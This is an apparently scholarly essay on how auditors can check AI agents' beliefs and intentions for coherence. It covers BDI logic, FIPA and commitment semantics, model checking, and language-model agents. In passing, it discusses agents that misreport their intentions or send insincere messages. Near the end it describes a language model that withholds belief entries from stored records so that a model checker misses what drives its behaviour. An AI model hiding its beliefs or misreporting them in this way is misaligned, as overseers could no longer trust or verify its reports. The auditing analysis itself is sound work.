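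Suppose the robot finds it most plausible that it can buy both food and equipment, next most plausible that it can buy either but not both, then that it can buy only the cheaper one, and least plausible that it can buy neither. When it learns that it can't buy both, it believes that it can still buy either one. If its selection function favors earlier plans, it keeps its plan to buy food at time 0 and drops its plan to buy equipment. The theorem also allows an agent to favor later plans. The part of the theorem about intentions is less informative than the part about beliefs, because the conditions on the selection function restate the rules for revising intentions.

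An agent of this kind stays committed to its plans as long as they are coherent with its beliefs, so it needs no separate commitment strategy. Because it has no goals, it can discard a plan that has become impossible but can't replace it. When the mail server fails, nothing in the two databases gives the report agent a reason to try a courier. Van Zee and Doder hoped to add goals so that agents could also replace plans.

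### One plan, two descriptions

Khaitovich and Özgün call intention *hyperintensional*, meaning that an agent can intend one thing and not another even though the two are true in exactly the same worlds. One of the cases that led them to this view is a patient who intends a 50% chance of keeping his teeth but not a 50% chance of losing them.

In another of their cases, a clerk sells tickets at a station with two platforms. Each train's number consists of its platform and departure hour, so train (2;13) leaves from platform 2 at 13:00. A customer asks for a ticket for that train, and the clerk looks for it in the pile. He knows how the numbers work, but he is thinking only about finding the right ticket. Khaitovich and Özgün conclude that he intends the customer to have a ticket for train (2;13) but doesn't intend her to have a ticket for a train from platform 2.

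An earlier theory by Beddor and Goldstein represents the clerk's problem as a division of the possible worlds into cells, one for each ticket he might hand over. This can't separate the two descriptions, because the worlds in which the customer gets a ticket for train (2;13) are the same as those in which she gets one for the 13:00 from platform 2. Khaitovich and Özgün instead treat decision problems as basic objects, and specify for each basic sentence which problems it would help to solve. On their definition, an agent intends α when

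1. α is true in every world in which the agent's intentions are satisfied, and
2. α is at least a partial solution to the problem the agent is working on.

The second condition is that every basic sentence in α must bear on the problem. The clerk's problem is about train numbers, so a sentence about platforms fails this condition. If a sentence bears on the problem and follows necessarily from what the agent intends, the agent intends it too.

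An auditor who rephrases a question and gets a different answer therefore can't immediately conclude that the agent is incoherent. The clerk can coherently say yes when asked whether he intends the customer to have a ticket for train (2;13), and no when asked whether he intends her to leave from platform 2, as long as the "no" means that he lacks the second intention. If it means that he intends her *not* to leave from platform 2, he is incoherent, because no world satisfies both intentions.

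Some rewordings of a question about an agent's intentions should never change its answer. For example, "I will attend the workshop and the conference" and "it is not the case that I will fail to attend the workshop or fail to attend the conference" are equivalent and contain the same basic sentences. An agent that intends one must therefore intend the other, whatever problem it is working on. If its answers differ, it has either departed from this logic or misreported its intentions. Repeating both questions in fresh conversations may help to show which.

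The theory is harder to apply when a new wording brings in a new subject, because it takes as given both the basic sentences and the problems they help to solve. Someone could excuse almost any pair of answers afterwards by claiming that the second question was about something the agent wasn't trying to decide. To prevent this, the auditor should establish what the agent is trying to decide before asking about its intentions. It also helps to ask whether the agent knows that the two descriptions are equivalent, since a clerk who didn't understand the numbers would give the same two answers.

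An agent's plan is still inconsistent with its beliefs if the agent believes it can't carry the plan out. In Khaitovich and Özgün's logic, an agent that intends two things also intends them both together, so the auditor can test the agent's intentions jointly against its beliefs, as long as the auditor uses the agent's own wording.

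## The case that mental states cannot be checked from outside

The tests described so far start from a list of what an agent believes and intends. In the 1990s, engineers who wanted programs from different companies to work together began to define messages by the sender's beliefs and intentions, which made it a practical question whether anyone could obtain such a list.

### Messages defined by the sender's mind

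An *agent communication language* gives each message an explicit type, such as "inform" or "request", along with its content. KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, was the first that many projects shared. It treated every agent as a store of facts and the message "tell: it is raining" as a report of an entry in that store, even if the program contained no such store. *A survey of agent interoperability protocols* (2025) lists the lack of formal definitions for KQML's message types among the obstacles to its large-scale use.

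The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body of companies and universities, set out to supply such definitions. It took most of them from Arcol, a France Télécom language that *Response to FIPA Call For Proposals* had proposed as a standard. FIPA approved a first version at a meeting in Munich (FIPA, 1997) and later issued the definitions as a full standard (FIPA, 2002). The definitions use a logic close to Cohen and Levesque's. Belief obeys KD45, and an intention is a persistent goal that makes the agent act.

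Suppose agent i informs agent j that φ. Writing BEL_i for what i believes, the standard gives the message a precondition and a *rational effect*:

Precondition: BEL_i φ ∧ ¬BEL_i(Bif_j φ ∨ Uif_j φ)

Rational effect: BEL_j φ

Bif_j φ means that j believes φ or believes ¬φ. Uif_j φ means that j has no belief either way but thinks one of the two more likely. So i must believe φ and must not believe that j already has a view about φ. If i thinks that j is leaning one way or believes the opposite, it should use "confirm" or "disconfirm" instead. The rational effect is i's reason for sending the message, but it isn't guaranteed, because j may not trust i.

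The FIPA standard defines "agree" as a special case of "inform". An agent that agrees to send a report by Friday informs the client that it intends to send it by Friday, so it must believe that it has this intention. The standard also assumes that agents are never wrong about their own attitudes. So an agent that complies with the standard has every intention it announces.

An agent that receives a message is entitled to believe that the sender met the precondition. A client who receives "agreed, by Friday" and "nothing can go out before Monday" from the same agent can therefore infer that the agent intends to meet the Friday deadline and believes it can't. FIPA's agents give up a goal once they believe they can't achieve it, so either the agent changed its mind between the two messages or one of the messages broke the standard. The client can thus test for consistency from the messages alone,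 as long as it can tell which agents comply.

### Singh's argument

In 1998 Munindar Singh, whose objections to Cohen and Levesque came up earlier, argued that nobody can tell this. His argument has three premises:

1. A standard for agents from different vendors needs a test of compliance. When an exchange breaks down, it must be possible to determine which agent is at fault.
2. Under FIPA's definitions, whether an agent complies depends on what it believes and intends.
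3. Nobody can uniquely determine the beliefs and intentions of an arbitrary program from its design and its environment.

If all three are true, nobody can enforce the standard.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which Singh defends with an agent called Avi that informs another agent, Bob, that it is raining. Checking whether Avi complied requires finding out whether Avi believes that it is raining. One could look in the program for the word "raining" in a data structure labelled "beliefs". But most practical agents have no such structure, so this criterion would exclude them from the standard. It also works poorly for agents that do have one, because two agents may have identical lists of "beliefs" and still act differently if the rest of their code differs. One might consult its list before every decision while the other writes to its list and never reads it, and it would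 be strange to say that they believe the same things.

Without the label, Avi's designer can claim that some other variable, or the program as a whole, represents the belief, and a critic can deny it. Singh concludes that compliance would then depend on how the designer documents the program. Anyone could make an agent compliant by adding a comment that says the program is correct.

Vendors hide their code, and that alone would prevent a client from checking an agent's beliefs and intentions. But Singh says in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* that current theories of belief and intention don't determine an agent's attitudes uniquely, even for someone who knows exactly how the agent works. If he is right, an auditor with full access to the program couldn't check them either. The obvious reply is to produce a theory that does determine them, and Wooldridge formally defined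 what verifying compliance from a program would then involve.

Singh also thought that FIPA's conditions were wrong for many ordinary exchanges. If Avi and Bob have been haggling, Avi may want to finish with "Okay, so the price is $5". But Avi believes Bob already knows the price, so the conditions don't allow Avi to inform him. The assumption that everyone is sincere is a bigger problem, because companies wanted agents for buying, selling and negotiating, where one can't assume sincerity. FIPA acknowledged in a footnote that an agent might have reasons not to be sincere, such as protecting confidential information, but treated such cases as outside the standard's scope.

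### Meaning as public commitment

Singh proposed defining messages by what they commit the sender to. Someone who raises a hand at an auction has made a bid, whatever they were thinking. Likewise, an agent that tells a client "I'll send the report by Friday" owes the client the report by Friday.

A commitment has a debtor x, a creditor y, a context G and a content p. The context is the group or institution whose rules apply. Following the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, Singh holds that a speaker makes three claims at once: that the message is true, that it is sincere, and that the speaker is in a position to send it. He turns each claim into a commitment. In the notation used here, with G left out except where it is the creditor, two of his definitions are:

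| Message | Truth | Sincerity | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| inform(x, y, p) | C(x, y, p) | C(x, y, BEL_x p) | C(x, G, inform(x, y, p) ⇝ p) |
| promise(x, y, p) | C(x, y, RFp) | C(x, y, INTEND_x Fp) | C(x, G, promise(x, y, p) ⇝ RFp) |

Fp means that p will be true at some point, and R picks out the actual course of events. The arrow ⇝ expresses reliability. Roughly, x vouches to the group that when it says p, p is true, and that when it promises p, p will happen.

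The table still includes beliefs and intentions, but only as things the sender vouches for. If a stuck rain sensor leads Avi to say that it is raining when it isn't, Avi has met FIPA's condition on belief but broken its commitment to the truth, which Bob can discover by looking out of the window. If Avi lies about the rain but happens to be right, it has kept that commitment but broken FIPA's condition. The lie also breaks Avi's commitment to sincerity, but Bob has no dependable way to show this.

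Formally, a commitment, like an intention, holds when its content is true on every path in a certain set. But the messages determine the set for a commitment, rather than the agent's state of mind. Singh's definition doesn't require this set to be nonempty or to overlap with B or I, so a debtor can have commitments that it can't keep. That seems right, since people do promise incompatible things.

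### The life of one commitment

Suppose that on Monday the agent promises the client a report by 5 p.m. on Friday, under a service agreement that allows either side to withdraw until noon on Wednesday. Anyone who can see the messages can keep a record of the commitment:

| Event | What an observer can check | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Creation: the agent sends its promise. | Who sent it, when, and whether the agreement makes such a message binding | Whether the agent plans to send anything |
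| Discharge: the report arrives on Friday morning. | The time of arrival, and whether it is the report they agreed on | Whether the agent followed a plan or got lucky |
| Cancellation: the agent withdraws on Tuesday. | Whether it withdrew before the deadline, and whether it owes anything in return | When it really gave up the plan, and why |
| Violation: 5 p.m. on Friday passes with no report and no valid withdrawal. | That nothing arrived | Whether it lied, changed its mind, or tried and failed |

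Singh calls rules such as the Wednesday deadline *metacommitments*. Without them, an agent could escape any promise by cancelling it a minute before it was due.

Singh's formula for a promise also sets no deadline, requiring only that p be true at some point. If p is "the client has the report", no record, however long, can show that the agent broke its promise, because it might still deliver tomorrow. An outsider has the same difficulty with Cohen and Levesque's persistent goals. With a promise, the parties can easily fix this by writing "by Friday" into its content.

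Even a public record can be ambiguous. In *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (Chopra, Artikis and colleagues, 2011), Chopra points out that messages can cross in transit. A customer may then infer from the messages it has seen that a merchant owes it a delivery, while the merchant correctly infers from its own messages that it owes nothing. The observer's verdict depends on whose log it reads, unless the rules specify how to settle such cases.

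### What the record leaves out

An agent could keep every promise it makes and still be incoherent. Suppose it promises a report by Friday and intends to send it, but believes all week that nothing can go out before Monday. On Friday morning the mail server recovers and the report goes out. The record shows a commitment created and discharged, although the agent's beliefs and intentions conflicted for four days. If the agent had promised nothing, there would be no record at all. A coherent agent can also break a promise, for example because a courier has an accident.

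An observer can catch some incoherence by comparing the agent's stated commitments. If the agent promises the report by Friday and also tells the client that nothing can go out before Monday, it can't meet both commitments. An observer can point this out before Friday, without any view about the agent's mind. This is essentially the first step of the earlier test on a list of statements, applied to what the agent has vouched for instead of what it believes and intends. The client will often need nothing more. But the auditor wants to know whether the agent is confused, dishonest or careless, and can't tell from the conflict between the commitments because it is the same in each case.

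The wording of an auditor's question also affects what can be checked. An auditor who asks "Do you intend to send the report by Friday?" is asking the agent to report its own intention. The answer commits the agent to the truth of a claim about a mental state, and nobody can check that commitment by looking at the world. If the auditor asks "Will you send the report by Friday?" instead, the agent can answer with a promise, which the auditor can check. Someone who accepts Singh's argument should therefore ask the second question, although the answer reveals less about whether the agent has a plan.

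Singh allows that one might detect an agent's insincerity from contradictory statements it makes at about the same time, and that its other messages and acts might reveal its beliefs. But he denies that such evidence is reliable without significant assumptions about the agent's design and behavior. Those assumptions can't be justified in an open market, where anyone can bring any kind of agent, though an auditor who examines one agent for a month can sometimes justify them.

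The auditor also doesn't always need to know exactly what the agent believes. A standard has to provide a verdict on each message from each agent, so it matters to Singh that more than one set of beliefs can fit an agent. But if every reasonable way of assigning beliefs and intentions to an agent makes it incoherent, the auditor can call it incoherent without choosing among them. This depends on what counts as reasonable. If any awkward answer can be explained away as a lie, some coherent assignment will always exist, and Singh's argument applies to the auditor too.

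### Who was persuaded

By 2011 most specialists in agent communication seem to have accepted the practical conclusion. Chopra and colleagues, a group of nine that included Singh, agreed that definitions for open systems must rest on social concepts and that FIPA's definitions were unsuitable for such systems. Several of the nine had built their careers on commitments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a neutral panel's would be. But developers had reached a similar position in practice. JADE, a Java framework for building agents, offered FIPA's message types without implementing their meanings. An extension described in *Jade Semantics Add-on Programmer's guide* was meant to add some of the meaning, and one of its basic checks is that the content of an "inform" is a proposition rather than an action, which a program can check without knowing what any agent believes.

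The nine disagreed about how much commitments explain. Dignum objected that they move the problem without solving it, because the definition doesn't specify how a commitment affects what an agent does. Chopra replied that it isn't supposed to, since a commitment determines only when others may call the agent noncompliant. Bentahar pointed out that an agent can meet all its commitments by unauthorized means. A robot that robs a bank to pay for its shopping, for example, would still meet its commitments to the shopkeepers.

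Jones and Artikis doubted that assertions are commitments. They say an agent's assertion "ought" to be true only in the sense that meat ought to be ready after 90 minutes in the oven. "Ought" here expresses what one can expect if everything works as it should, not an obligation. If they are right, "inform" needs a different treatment from "promise", and a mistaken weather report is a malfunction rather than a broken commitment.

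Others kept the mental definitions. Paurobally, Cunningham and Jennings (2004), in *Verifying the Contract Net Protocol*, complain that work on commitments concentrates on making and settling agreements, tends to rely on a central institution, and neglects agents that talk to share experience or learn about their surroundings. In *A Formal Framework for Agent Interaction Semantics*, they say the charge of unverifiability can be contested, but they don't contest it there. They simplify FIPA's definitions by dropping the condition about what the receiver already thinks, which removes the problem with "Okay, so the price is $5". They also move sincerity and trust out of the meaning of each message and into separate assumptions, which a designer can relax when agents compete.

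Paurobally and colleagues use beliefs and intentions to examine the contract net protocol, in which a manager invites bids for a task, accepts some of them and hears back from the winners. A published diagram of the protocol had a deadlock if every contractor declined to bid. It also gave the manager no way to decide whether the whole process had succeeded when some contractors finished and others failed. They wrote a version that specifies who believes what at each stage, and proved that it always terminates.

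This is a good argument for using mental terms in design, but it doesn't show how to check whether someone else's agent is sincere, because the framework assumes sincerity where it is needed. Singh himself suggested that developers might use beliefs and intentions to build their own agents, as long as they didn't expect to know those of other people's agents. An auditor should also be careful about borrowing the framework's axioms. Under one of them, an agent doesn't intend what it believes is already true, but the axioms don't include INTEND p → ¬BEL ¬p, the principle that the report agent violates.

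### Agents built on language models

The protocols that connect language-model agents mostly avoid the dispute by leaving meaning out. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic proposed, links a model to tools and data, and the Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) carries messages between agents. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) observes that MCP deliberately leaves the meaning of messages largely unspecified. According to *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025), both protocols rely on the model to interpret descriptions of what a tool or agent can do, and nobody can verify that it interprets them correctly. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) gives the example of a formally correct flight-booking request where nothing ensures that sender and receiver mean the same thing by "New York".

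Some researchers have answered with Singh's arguments. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025), which comes from the school that developed commitments, repeats that definitions based on mental states don't suit agents whose internal representations are hidden. *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (2026) reports that many modern approaches define messages by the observable state of an interaction. *G2CP* (2026) returns to structured messages for language-model agents. Its messages contain operations on a shared graph, and it claims to preserve the guarantees that commitments gave in the older languages.

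The example of Avi also applies to language-model agents. Such an agent may keep a file of notes headed "beliefs", but two agents with the same file can act differently if their underlying models differ, and an agent's notes may not affect what it does.

Singh's alternative is harder to apply to these agents than to the ones he had in mind. He could assume that each message was labelled as a promise or some other type. Language-model agents usually write ordinary prose, so an observer has to decide whether "I should be able to get that to you by Friday" is a promise, a prediction or a polite evasion before recording it. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study of language-model agents playing Among Us, a game in which some players must hide their role from the rest, had to sort free-form dialogue into categories such as assertions, requests and promises.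 An auditor can avoid some of this guesswork by asking the agent to restate its answer as a promise with a deadline. But the agent may then answer more cautiously, so the auditor may get a clear commitment that differs from the one the first answer suggested.

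## The case for checking the agent's program

Singh's argument assumes that nobody can determine what an arbitrary program believes or intends, even with full access to its code. Michael Wooldridge agreed that this was true of belief and intention as FIPA's standard used them, but he thought that defining them in terms of a program's states could let an observer check compliance.

### The conformance problem

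In *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Wooldridge (1998) asked when an independent observer could determine whether an agent conforms to the definitions of its messages. The observer has the agent's program and a communication language that restricts what a sender may say. The *conformance problem* is to decide whether the program satisfies those restrictions whenever it sends a message.

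FIPA's "inform" message, for example, requires the sender to believe the content. The observer must therefore find out whether the program could ever send "inform p" when the agent doesn't believe p. Past messages can't settle this, because they cover only the situations that have come up so far. Wooldridge treats the requirement as a specification, like "never divide by zero", so checking conformance becomes a problem in ordinary program verification.

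One obstacle is that no method works for every program. Suppose the report agent first runs some other program and, if that program ever finishes, tells the client that the mail server is up without having checked. The agent breaks the rule only if the other program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it finishes. A procedure that could decide whether any given agent conforms could also decide whether any given program finishes, so no such procedure exists. *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties* (2022) proves a similar result for a broad range of properties of robots. It also proves a limit on what anyone can verify by interacting with them.

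These results leave open whether an observer can prove that a particular program conforms, or can check every program of some restricted kind. In 1998 Wooldridge gave two examples of frameworks in which the observer can always reach a verdict, one based on propositional logic and the other on a logic of knowledge. Checking conformance in these frameworks is co-NP-complete, which means that a proposed counterexample is quick to check, but no one knows a method that quickly confirms every program that conforms. For example, suppose an agent's memory is a list of propositional sentences and the agent may inform others only of what follows from them. A counterexample is then a situation in which every sentence on the list is true and the message is false. FIPA's language also has quantifiers such as "every" and "some", and once a logic has these, no procedure can decide in every case whether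 one sentence follows from others.

The other obstacle is that nobody knew how to attribute FIPA's mental states to programs, as Wooldridge (1999) points out in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*. This obstacle would remain even if the program were so small that the observer could list all its states. Agerri (2006) explains the difficulty in terms of possible worlds. A logician can give an agent a set of accessible worlds, but it isn't clear what in a running system corresponds to that set. A *grounded semantics* removes this obstacle. It defines mental terms by the states of a program, so a claim about what the agent believes is a claim about the program.

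### What a program knows

Wooldridge's 1999 solution replaces belief with knowledge, which Fagin and colleagues had already defined for arbitrary programs. The definition uses two kinds of state:

- An agent's *local state* consists of the point its program has reached and the current values of its variables.
- A *global state* consists of the local states of everything in the system, including the agent's surroundings.

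An agent can't distinguish two global states if its own local state is the same in both. It *knows* p if p is true in every reachable global state that it can't distinguish from the actual one.

Suppose the report agent sends a test signal to the mail server and logs whether it gets a reply. It gets one only if the server and the network are both working, so there are four global states:

| Global state | Server | Network | Agent's log |
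|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up | working | reply |
| 2 | up | broken | no reply |
| 3 | down | working | no reply |
| 4 | down | broken | no reply |

Let the log be the agent's whole local state. In state 1, the agent knows the server is up, because no other state has a reply in the log. In state 3, the server is down, but the agent doesn't know this, because its log would look the same in state 2, where the server is up. It does know that no mail can go out, since that is true in states 2, 3 and 4.

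Wooldridge's language has four types of message, each with a condition on what the sender knows:

| Message | What the sender must know |
|---|---|
| inform p | p |
| ask whether p | neither p nor ¬p |
| commit to doing a before q | that it will do a before q becomes true |
| refrain from a until q | that it won't do a until q becomes true |

In state 1, the agent may inform the client that the server is up, but may not ask whether it is. In the other three states, it may ask, and it may inform the client that no mail can go out. It is never allowed to inform the client that the server is down, even in states 3 and 4, where this is true.

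An auditor can work all this out without finding anything in the program labelled "belief". Wooldridge stresses that an agent can know p without having p in a database or a variable. So the designer can't make the agent comply by renaming a variable or adding a comment, which Singh worried might be possible.

The condition on commitments is very strict. To commit to sending the report before Friday evening, the agent must know that it will do so. If the agent cannot now rule out that the server will stay down all week, the commitment is improper. Under Singh's definitions, by contrast, an agent can commit to something and then fail to do it.

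This strictness also means that the agent can't properly commit to a Friday delivery and, in the same local state, inform the client that nothing can go out before Monday, because it would have to know two things that can't both be true. By checking what the agent knows, the auditor can tell which message was improper, or whether both were.

The definition needs to cover every state the system could reach in any run, but the formula in the 1999 paper compares only the moments of a single run. Suppose the agent asks just once whether the server is up, and the server doesn't change while the agent is in the local state in which it asks. The answer is then the same at every moment of the run when the agent is in that state, so the formula implies that the agent already knows the answer and shouldn't have asked. Including other runs, where the answer is different, fixes this.

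Wooldridge illustrates the method with a program that sets x to 5 and commits not to announce that x is greater than 6 until x equals 7. It then counts up to 7 and makes the announcement. Proving that it conforms is straightforward because a program always knows the values of its own variables. But his programs can store whole numbers of any size, which is enough to simulate any computer, so the general obstacle still applies and each program needs its own proof.

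### From knowledge to belief and intention

Whatever an agent knows in this sense is true, because the actual global state is always among the states it can't rule out. Adding a fifth state, in which the server replied to the signal and then crashed, shows how demanding this definition is. The log shows a reply, as in state 1, so the agent can't tell the two states apart and never knows that the server is up. A single rare failure therefore makes "the server is up" an improper message in every state.

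One way to model fallible belief is to let B be the plausible states among those the agent can't distinguish. If state 5 isn't plausible, then in both state 1 and state 5 the agent believes that the server is up, which is false in state 5. These beliefs obey KD45 as long as every local state has at least one plausible global state, because B is then never empty and every state in B has the same B.

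But the program doesn't determine which states are plausible. If its designer decides, he can excuse any false message afterwards by calling the failure implausible. The auditor should therefore settle the list of plausible states before looking at any messages, for instance by including only failures that happen more than once in a thousand tests.

Intention is harder to ground. Agerri proposes to treat goals and intentions, like knowledge, as relations between the states of a system, but we still have to find the right relation. If we say that a program intends whatever happens on every plausible run from its current state, then the agent with the noisy printer intends to make noise when it is certain to print, and a program stuck in a loop intends to stay stuck. The runs show what the program will do, but not which results it is trying to achieve.

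Knowledge in this sense also doesn't have to affect what an agent does. Singh's agent that never reads its list of "beliefs" still knows what the list records, because the information is in its local state. An agent that stores a large number knows its prime factors, though computing them might take centuries. This definition may be acceptable for deciding which messages an agent may send, but it doesn't help an auditor who wants to know whether the agent's attitudes guide its actions.

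### Beliefs and intentions as parts of a program

The other way to ground belief and intention is to consider only programs written in a language with built-in beliefs and intentions, such as Rao's AgentSpeak. An AgentSpeak agent has a store of beliefs and a library of plans. Each plan specifies an event that triggers it, a condition on the agent's beliefs and a series of steps. An intention is a plan, or a stack of plans and sub-plans, that the agent has started but not finished.

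AgentSpeak defines belief, desire and intention, and Moreira, Wooldridge and Bordini (2011) use these definitions to give a grounded meaning to the messages that AgentSpeak agents exchange. An auditor can check whether such an agent intends to send a report by looking for that goal among its unfinished plans.

Singh is right that this approach excludes most programs. His other complaint, that the labels might mean nothing, is weaker here because the same interpreter runs every AgentSpeak agent. It checks the beliefs when it selects a plan, then carries out the intentions step by step, so an entry in either store has a standard role. But the interpreter doesn't ensure that an entry's name fits its content. For example, a programmer could call a belief "server_down" and add it whenever the printer runs out of paper.

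*Model Checking for Multiagent Systems* (Wooldridge, Huget and colleagues, 2006) describes MABLE, a simple programming language, similar to C, in which intentions have a smaller role. Each agent has sets of facts that represent its beliefs, desires and intentions. An agent has to observe certain variables to learn their values, and its beliefs about them can become false if another agent later changes them. Desires and intentions matter mainly when agents communicate. A programmer can add "intend to send the report" to an agent's facts without writing any code that sends it, so finding this entry doesn't show an auditor that the agent is committed to sending the report.

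In MABLE, the developer defines the message types in a separate file, and a sender waits until it believes that a message's precondition is true. If the precondition of "inform p" is that the sender believes p, no agent can send an insincere "inform", though a sender may wait forever. Alternatively, the developer can let messages go out immediately and test the claim that the agent always believes what it says. Huget and Wooldridge (2004) describe how to express compliance with a communication language as claims of this kind, which a program can check.

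Some later languages had verification as a central purpose. Dennis and Farwer's *Gwendolen* describes a BDI language built on the Agent Infrastructure Layer, a toolkit of Java classes, for use with a checker called Java PathFinder. Earlier researchers had to encode beliefs and goals in their checker's terms, and redo at least part of this work for each new agent language. The toolkit provides structures that several languages can share.

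Storing beliefs and intentions explicitly doesn't make them consistent. Unless the programmer prevents it, an agent may continue with a plan to mail the report while its belief store lists the mail server as down. The auditor can check the stores for this conflict at any one moment, but needs another method to find out whether it could ever arise.

### How a model checker searches every run

A model checker starts from the program's initial state and lists every event that could come next, including the agent's own acts and changes in its surroundings. It works out the state that results from each event, then repeats the process from each new state. It doesn't explore the same state twice. If the number of states is finite, the search eventually ends, and it covers all possible runs even if some go on forever.

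Suppose the report agent has just two rules for handling news:

1. When the client asks for the report, plan to mail it today.
2. On hearing that no mail can go out today, believe this and drop any plan to mail the report today.

The client may ask once, and the news may come once, in either order. After adopting the plan, the agent mails the report unless the news arrives first. In the diagram, PLAN marks the states where the agent intends to mail the report today, and OUTAGE marks those where it believes that no mail can go out today:

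```
start ──┬── request ── PLAN ──┬── mails report ── news ── OUTAGE
        │                     │
        │                     └── news ── OUTAGE (plan dropped)
        │
        └── news ── OUTAGE ── request ── PLAN and OUTAGE
```

There are seven states. The auditor wants to check that the agent never intends to mail the report today while believing that it can't, written □¬(INTEND p ∧ BEL ¬p), where p is "the report goes out by mail today". The claim fails in the last state on the bottom branch. The checker returns the run that led there, in which the news came before the request.

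The programmer had considered news that arrives after the request, but not before it. A tester who always began with a request would have missed the error. If rule 1 applies only when the agent doesn't believe there is an outage, the agent turns down the late request, and the claim holds in every state.

Checking that something will *eventually* happen takes a different kind of search. To test whether every request leads to a report, the checker looks for an endless run with a request and no report. In a finite system, an endless run must revisit some state, so the checker can look for a loop. Even with the new rule, not every request leads to a report, because the client gets nothing if the news comes first.

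Some loops aren't realistic, such as one where the agent is always ready to mail the report but other programs take every turn. Agerri describes *fairness* conditions that exclude such runs. Under the simplest condition, a process that is continuously able to act must eventually do so.

The MABLE compiler translates both the agents and the claims about them into the input of an existing checker, SPIN. The system has to be finite, and it has to be closed, meaning that it can't take input from outside while it runs. The developer therefore has to represent the surroundings as another agent and decide what that agent can do. If the developer leaves out the possibility that the server recovers at noon, the checker won't consider any run in which that happens.

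The number of states can also grow very quickly. Thirty independent true-or-false facts allow more than a billion combinations. Wooldridge and colleagues considered making MABLE more like Java, but decided that the additions would almost certainly have made verification impossible.

A successful search still establishes what no number of conversations could, because it covers situations the auditor never thought to test. The search also doesn't depend on whether the agent's beliefs are true. In the example, the news can arrive whether or not there is an outage.

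To check an agent's program, someone has to see its code. Vendors who won't show it to clients might show it to an independent laboratory, which could certify a particular version. The client would then need some assurance that the agent it is dealing with runs that version.

### Programs that include a language model

Wooldridge's definition of knowledge also applies to a language model. The model's local state consists of its weights and the text it has received and produced so far, so what it knows is well defined, but it knows very little. If a user tells the model that the server is up, the model doesn't know that it is, because a lying user could have typed the same words. Under the 1999 rules, nearly everything the model might say about the server would be improper.

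A model checker can't search all of a language model's runs either. With a vocabulary of 100,000 *tokens* (words or pieces of words), there are 10^5000 possible texts of 1,000 tokens. Most language models also generate text partly at random, and give almost every continuation at least a tiny probability. So for almost any rule about what the model writes, a complete search, if it were possible, would find a run that breaks it. An auditor would want to know how likely such a run is.

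Explicit stores of beliefs and plans are still useful if a conventional BDI program sits between the language model and the outside world. The language model could read the client's emails and turn them into entries such as "report requested" or "no mail today". The BDI program would store these entries, adopt plans and carry them out. The checker can then treat the language model as a part of the environment that may produce any entry on a fixed list at any time.

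In the small program with two rules, for example, the language model could supply the request and the news. Once the programmer has corrected rule 1, the agent's stored plan never conflicts with its stored beliefs, whether the request or the news comes first. This holds however the language model works, even if someone replaces it.

The fixed list is a serious restriction, because people use language models largely for situations that nobody has listed in advance. If the model may also write new plans, the original check doesn't cover them. The BDI program could run the checker on each new plan before adopting it, but only if the checker has a description of every step. Writing that description is feasible for "upload the file" but much less so for "persuade the client to wait".

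A more fundamental objection is that the stores may not drive the agent's behavior. If the language model receives the stored beliefs and plans as text and then chooses the agent's actions, it may ignore them. The stores could contain a consistent plan to send the report on Monday while the model sends it on Wednesday. An auditor who checked only the stores would learn little about what the agent would do.

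The objection is weaker if the language model has no access to the mail system and the BDI program acts only on stored intentions, because then no report goes out without a stored intention to send it. The auditor can confirm this from the ordinary code that controls access to the mail system, without understanding the model's weights.

The stored beliefs can still differ from whatever guides the language model's suggestions. Suppose the language model reads that the server will be unreliable until Monday, makes no entry about this, and then suggests only plans that avoid email. The stores are consistent, but the belief that explains the agent's behavior isn't in them. Training could make this more common if the language model gets better results by leaving out entries that would block its plans. The model checker wouldn't detect the omission, because it has to allow for runs in which the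 news never arrives, and the BDI program can't distinguish this run from one of those.

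## The case for testing reports against decisions

An agent's choices may reveal a belief that is missing from its stored records, as with the language model that suggests only plans that avoid email. An auditor can ask such a model how likely the mail server is to fail, ask it in a separate conversation to choose how to send a report, and check whether the two answers are consistent. The auditor can do this with only black-box access, but needs a reason to think that choices can reveal what an agent believes.

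### Belief as whatever best predicts behavior

*Interpretationism* is the view that a system has whichever beliefs and desires best predict its behavior, on the assumption that it is rational. One of Daniel Dennett's examples is a chess computer. Predicting its next move from the physics of its circuits or from its code would take its opponent far too long. The opponent can predict the move much more easily by assuming that the computer wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will choose a good move. Dennett holds that being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs and desires.

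Dennett argues that predictions based on beliefs pick up a real pattern, so beliefs are not just a convenient fiction. He imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's body from physics alone. They would still miss that the stockbroker could have placed the same order with countless other movements.

Donald Davidson reached a similar view by asking how anyone could interpret a speaker of an unknown language. If a man says the same words whenever it rains, they probably mean that it is raining, but only if he believes that it is. To find out what he believes, we would have to know what his words mean. Davidson's solution was to assume that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right. He thought this assumption was unavoidable, because if we could make no sense of what someone said and did, we would have no grounds for thinking that he had beliefs at all.

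Davidson compared this to a problem in decision theory. A choice depends on what the agent believes and on what it wants, and we can't observe either directly. But we can infer a lot about both from a pattern of choices if we assume the agent is reasonably coherent.

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman applied the view to AI in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). As they state it, a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. Smolin and Wilder quote this statement in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026).

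Singh argued that nobody can uniquely determine an arbitrary program's beliefs. Interpretationists can agree and still deny that any fact about those beliefs is hidden. In their view, if two ways of assigning beliefs predict the program's behavior equally well, there is no further fact about which is right, just as there is no fact about whether a temperature is really in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

Other philosophers want more than prediction. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider a model's internal representations as well as its dispositions to act. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine the idea that language models resemble photocopiers or printing presses, and that even their new sentences may inherit their meaning from text that people wrote. If so, a model's statement that a patient has a 30%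 chance of heart disease might only echo what doctors tend to write. An auditor can still ask whether the number explains the model's later decisions without settling this question.

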